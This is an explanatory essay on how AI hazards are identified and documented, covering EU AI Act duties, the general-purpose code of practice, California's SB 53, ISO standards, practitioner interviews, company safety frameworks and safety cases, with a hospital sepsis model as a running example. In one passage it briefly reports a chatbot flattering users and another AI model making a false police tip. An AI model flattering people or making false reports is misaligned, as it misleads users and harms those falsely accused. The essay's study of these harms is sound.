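How a case is classified also depends on how thoroughly it was investigated. If outsiders have only a company's public statements, it may look as though nobody foresaw the hazard, but a single internal email can show that somebody knew and did nothing. Thorough investigations will therefore tend to find more foreknowledge, so the number of published cases in each category is a poor guide to which breakdown is most common.

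The hospital can at least record its own successes. Suppose the creatinine check rejects 40 values on the morning of the laboratory's upgrade, and the interface engineer enters this in the hazard log. Even though no patient was harmed, the entry would be direct evidence that somebody foresaw a failure and built a safeguard that kept wrong values out of the model.

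## What rules require and what developers do

Whether a developer must keep a hazard log depends on what its system does and where the system is sold. The main rules require developers to deal with hazards in some form, but none of those below requires every developer to use a particular technique, such as FMEA or STPA.

| Rule | Covers | Status in December 2026 | Way of finding hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
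| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices | Law, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Left to the developer, who must make the remaining risk acceptable |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | The most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Sets out steps, but leaves the technique open |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier models, meaning the most powerful ones | In effect since January 2026 | Left to the developer, who must publish its approach |
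| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | 2019 edition | Sets out steps, but leaves the technique open |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | Calls for safety analysis and leaves room for several techniques |

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

*Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires a developer to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must also estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse and take account of what it learns after release. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable.

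Developers must design risks out as far as technically feasible and add safeguards against those they cannot remove. They must also give users information and, where appropriate, training. For the chemotherapy patients, the hospital could not simply put a warning on the screen if it could get better records to train the system on.

The duty covers only risks that a developer could foresee and could reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Before release, it may be impossible to foresee a new heart drug that hides a racing pulse. A late round caused by a staff shortage might fall outside the article because the developer may be unable to reasonably reduce that risk in these ways.

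Developers must test before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. This prevents a team from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, but the article sets no minimum number of cases. If the hospital allows the model to miss 10 per cent of sepsis cases and tests it on 20 septic patients, the model can miss two and still pass. A model that really misses 20 per cent of cases would pass this test about 21 per cent of the time. With 50 patients and five permitted misses, it would pass about 5 per cent of the time.

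Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. These include the system's limits, its accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Article 11 also lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form.

Nurses and doctors would rely on a different document, the instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, these must describe the system's limits and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. Results for particular groups are required only "when appropriate", so a developer who never thought of chemotherapy patients as a separate group could leave out their results and believe the instructions were complete.

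Article 15 requires developers to declare the system's accuracy and keep its performance consistent throughout its life. If a system continues to learn after release, they must also control feedback loops, in which its outputs distort its later inputs. The sepsis model would have this problem if it learned from records in which successful treatment looked like a false alarm. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on both subjects.

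Article 72 requires a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A sepsis model in a European hospital would probably belong to this second group, and existing medical device law would still apply to it in the meantime.

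### Standards for engineers

European bodies are writing standards to turn these duties into engineering practice. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May, has clauses on identifying hazards, planning tests, controlling risks and reviewing information from the system's use. It requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. It also allows other standards to require particular methods.

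The German public consultation on the draft ended on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A companion standard on quality management is further along, as formal voting on it closed in June. But CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists it as not yet harmonised, so following it does not give a developer a legal presumption of compliance.

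The draft draws on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Manufacturers following the standard must look for hazards in both normal use and fault conditions, which includes both the chemotherapy patients and the unit switch. They may use FMEA, fault trees or another technique, and set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Since February 2026, the US FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a related standard that refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 for guidance on risk. US law also allows the maker of an AI device to get advance approval for specified changes, such as retraining on data from new patients, if it explains how it will test those changes. This gives the maker a reason to think about the hazards of an update before making it.

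ISO/PAS 8800 extends car safety standards to AI components, covering both malfunctions and hazards that arise when a system works as designed. It adds guidance on training data, safety analysis and the argument that a system is safe. For other machinery, the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses AI and functional safety, and the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn that guidance into requirements. According to the National Academies, this kind of work usually starts with hazard analysis and proceeds through safety requirements and testing to maintenance.

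### Rules for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single setting for analysts to study, so the EU's code of practice starts from broad kinds of harm. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks.

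The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full procedure. Developers list possible risks, using sources such as earlier incidents and near misses, and write scenarios for each. They test the model, including with open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They then compare the results with risk tiers defined mainly by the model's capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

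The code is more specific than Article 9 but still leaves much to judgement. Developers must use "state-of-the-art" methods and write an "appropriate" number of scenarios. One company might write three scenarios for cyberattacks and another 300, and each could argue that it had complied. The chapter covers models rather than finished products, although developers must consider how the surrounding software could affect the risk.

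One of its better features is the safety margin. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for weaknesses in their own assessment and consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose tests had missed half of the serious problems that later emerged would find it hard to justify a narrow margin.

Developers can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the law behind it. The Commission was due to begin enforcing that law on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

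California relies more on disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that developers must release reports on their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and send the state summaries of their internal assessments.

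The law requires a company to disclose its approach but sets no standard for its quality. A company that identifies hazards through an afternoon's discussion among six experts could comply by describing that discussion accurately. The law does penalise large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, so vague promises are safer for them than precise ones.

### What practitioners reported

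Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic approached 37 people and interviewed eight for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering. Only one described a formal process that their company tracked. The interviewees said such processes existed mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance.

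The researchers found the eight through personal contacts and referrals, so they were not a random sample. Even in a random sample of eight, one in eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1 per cent to 53 per cent. The interviews are more useful for identifying obstacles.

Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because a written record might make them culpable. Others considered the work too slow for software that changed every few weeks. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets that they had to update by hand. One designer was left out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A consultant complained that some companies did the analysis mainly to placate newer employees.

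One interviewee had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. Under this rule, an engineer whose warning led to a fix that prevented the failure would get no bonus. A company that wanted fewer failures would do better to pay for warnings that led to design changes.

The second study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, draws on interviews in the summer of 2022 with 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Most did research, advised product teams or managed projects, and only two were engineers. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews, but a team in a hurry can skip a review if it is optional.

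Lack of time was a common complaint. One research manager described having a month to build a set of test cases, which left little time to consider what the set might omit. The people who understood a possible harm were often outside the team, and finding and briefing them also took time.

Responsibility was often unclear too. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. The people who found a risk might also lack the authority to fix it. Product teams were judged on launching features, so they could see a request for more safety work as a threat to their targets. In the hospital example, an ethics adviser might be asked to find the chemotherapy problem when only the data team could delay the release.

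The interviewees liked the structure of FMEA and STPA, but wanted evidence that STPA worked before adopting it. One product manager thought companies would need to "hire an entirely new type of person" to use such methods. These were first impressions from people who were not experts in safety engineering and had heard each method explained for about five minutes.

Both studies describe practice in 2022 or earlier. Since then, engineers at Torc Robotics have adapted FMEA to machine learning, and Google has tried using STPA to analyze the reliability of its services. These examples show that large technology companies can make time for structured analysis, but they don't show how many companies do.

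### Company frameworks and system cards

The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies have relied mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI chooses the categories using its own research and advice from outside experts. The criteria provide a structured way to filter risks, but the method of finding them is closer to expert discussion than to FMEA or STPA.

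Google DeepMind came closer to hazard analysis when it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The company said it traced the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then worked out the minimum capability a model would need to play a part. This resembles building a fault tree. But Google DeepMind did this only within a few chosen areas of risk, so it could not use the method to discover an important area it had left out.

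Thresholds are useful when the danger comes from what a model can do, but less so when a model does something harmful with ordinary abilities. ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's false police tip didn't require a dangerous new capability, so a threshold for weapons or hacking would not have caught either. The EU code requires developers to include a model's capabilities in their risk tiers, but including its tendencies is optional.

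A system card usually reports the model's results on tests for these capabilities and what testers found by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Red-teaming can expose a hazard that nobody had listed. But a reader who sees 20 test results cannot tell whether the developers considered 20 hazards or 200. A hazard log would also record the hazards they considered but did not test, and their reasons.

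Almost none of the frameworks in mid-2025 defined acceptable levels of risk, according to recent assessments cited by CSET. CSET also cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The EU code would require both the definitions and the tests, at least from the companies that follow it.

### Safety cases

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, relies on safety cases. As the National Academies explain, every claim in one needs evidence and a line of reasoning that connects the two. A short safety case for the ward might look like this:

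```
The sepsis model is safe enough for this ward
├─ The hazard log has no serious gaps
│  └─ Two teams searched separately, and monitoring finds few new kinds of failure
├─ The risk from each hazard in the log is acceptable
│  ├─ Wrong creatinine unit: the range check stopped all 40 bad values
│  └─ Chemotherapy patients: nurses examine 97% of them on time
└─ These claims will stay true
   └─ Any change in the laboratory or the model triggers a new review
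```

The creatinine evidence supports only the claim about creatinine. If nobody has thought of the muted alert, the safety case contains no claim about it, and a reviewer who checks every line will find nothing wrong.

The hospital's confidence in its safety work depends heavily on whether the hazard log is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that the log has 20 hazards and the hospital is 99 per cent sure that it has controlled each one. If any mistakes are independent, the chance that it has controlled all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. If the hospital is only 60 per cent sure that the log has no serious gaps, the chance that the log has no serious gaps and all 20 hazards are controlled is 0.82 × 0.60, or about 49 per cent. Perfect safeguards for all 20 hazards would raise that figure only to 60 per cent.

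In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work had become largely a paperwork exercise.

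A team can guard against this by assigning someone to challenge the case and look for hazards missing from the log, instead of checking the evidence for those already in it. The EU code also requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. On the ward, one such condition would be the arrival of patients from a cancer clinic that has closed.

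### What model cards leave out

Many developers who publish a model card leave out the model's limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that only about 17 per cent had a completed section on limitations. Developers filled in the section on training far more often. Hugging Face hosts many small experiments, so the figure does not describe leading companies. It also measures only whether the section has content, so a section containing only "this model may make errors" would count.

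Large AI companies have not become steadily more open. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores them out of 100, was 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions and companies between the two years, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could get a high score by fully describing a poor process.

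The EU code will fill only part of this gap for the public. Developers send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only under limited conditions, which CSET criticises. Full publication would be risky, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker. A regulator can read such details without that risk, provided it has enough qualified staff. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

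### Do compulsory documents make systems safer?

Supporters of compulsory documents can point to the interviews, in which formal hazard analysis was found mainly in industries where regulators demanded it, and practitioners elsewhere struggled to get time for it. A legal duty gives the person who finds a hazard an argument that a product manager can't easily dismiss. Written criteria also make it harder for companies to change their standards to suit the results. Under the EU code, companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but CSET notes that they must do so before they know whether a particular model will meet it.

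Californian legislators made a similar case for disclosure. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to make developers accountable. The law's findings are more cautious, stating that the legislature intends to create more transparency but that collective safety will depend in part on the developers (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

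Critics reply that a company can produce a good document without improving its product. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts California's law with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed. That bill required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The group also wants government agencies to be able to set and update minimum standards.

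The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, with example wording and blank sections. It could help a small company avoid forgetting an important step, but a company could also fill in the blanks in an afternoon without changing how it works.

The effect of a rule depends on which step from awareness to reliability it strengthens. With the invented values used earlier for the five links, a hazard had a 23 per cent chance of leading to a lasting improvement. Suppose a new rule makes the hospital record every hazard it finds, but the extra writing takes time away from repairs, so it acts on 40 per cent of recorded hazards instead of 50:

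0.9 × 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 20%

The hospital would have better records and a slightly less safe model. Now suppose a different rule leaves the record-keeping alone but forbids release until the remaining risk is acceptable, which pushes the share of hazards acted on to 80 per cent:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 36%

Article 9 and the EU code both contain a requirement of the second kind, so the paperwork objection is weaker against them than against a pure disclosure law. The objection still has some force because the developer is the first to judge what is acceptable. A hospital under pressure to install its model could loosen the criteria instead of fixing the hazard.

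Compulsory records may also discourage people from looking for hazards. If lawyers can use a hazard log against a company, its managers may prefer a short one. To reduce this fear, the EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar protection for hazards a company has found and is working to fix would encourage longer logs, though it should not cover hazards the company has left alone for years.

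Inspectors could check whether a hazard log is only paperwork by choosing 20 entries and asking what changed because of each one. For the wrong creatinine unit, the hospital could show them the range check and the 40 values it rejected. If most of the other entries had led to no repair, test, warning or reasoned decision to accept the risk, and somebody had written them all in the week before the inspection, the critics would be right that this hospital's log was only paperwork.
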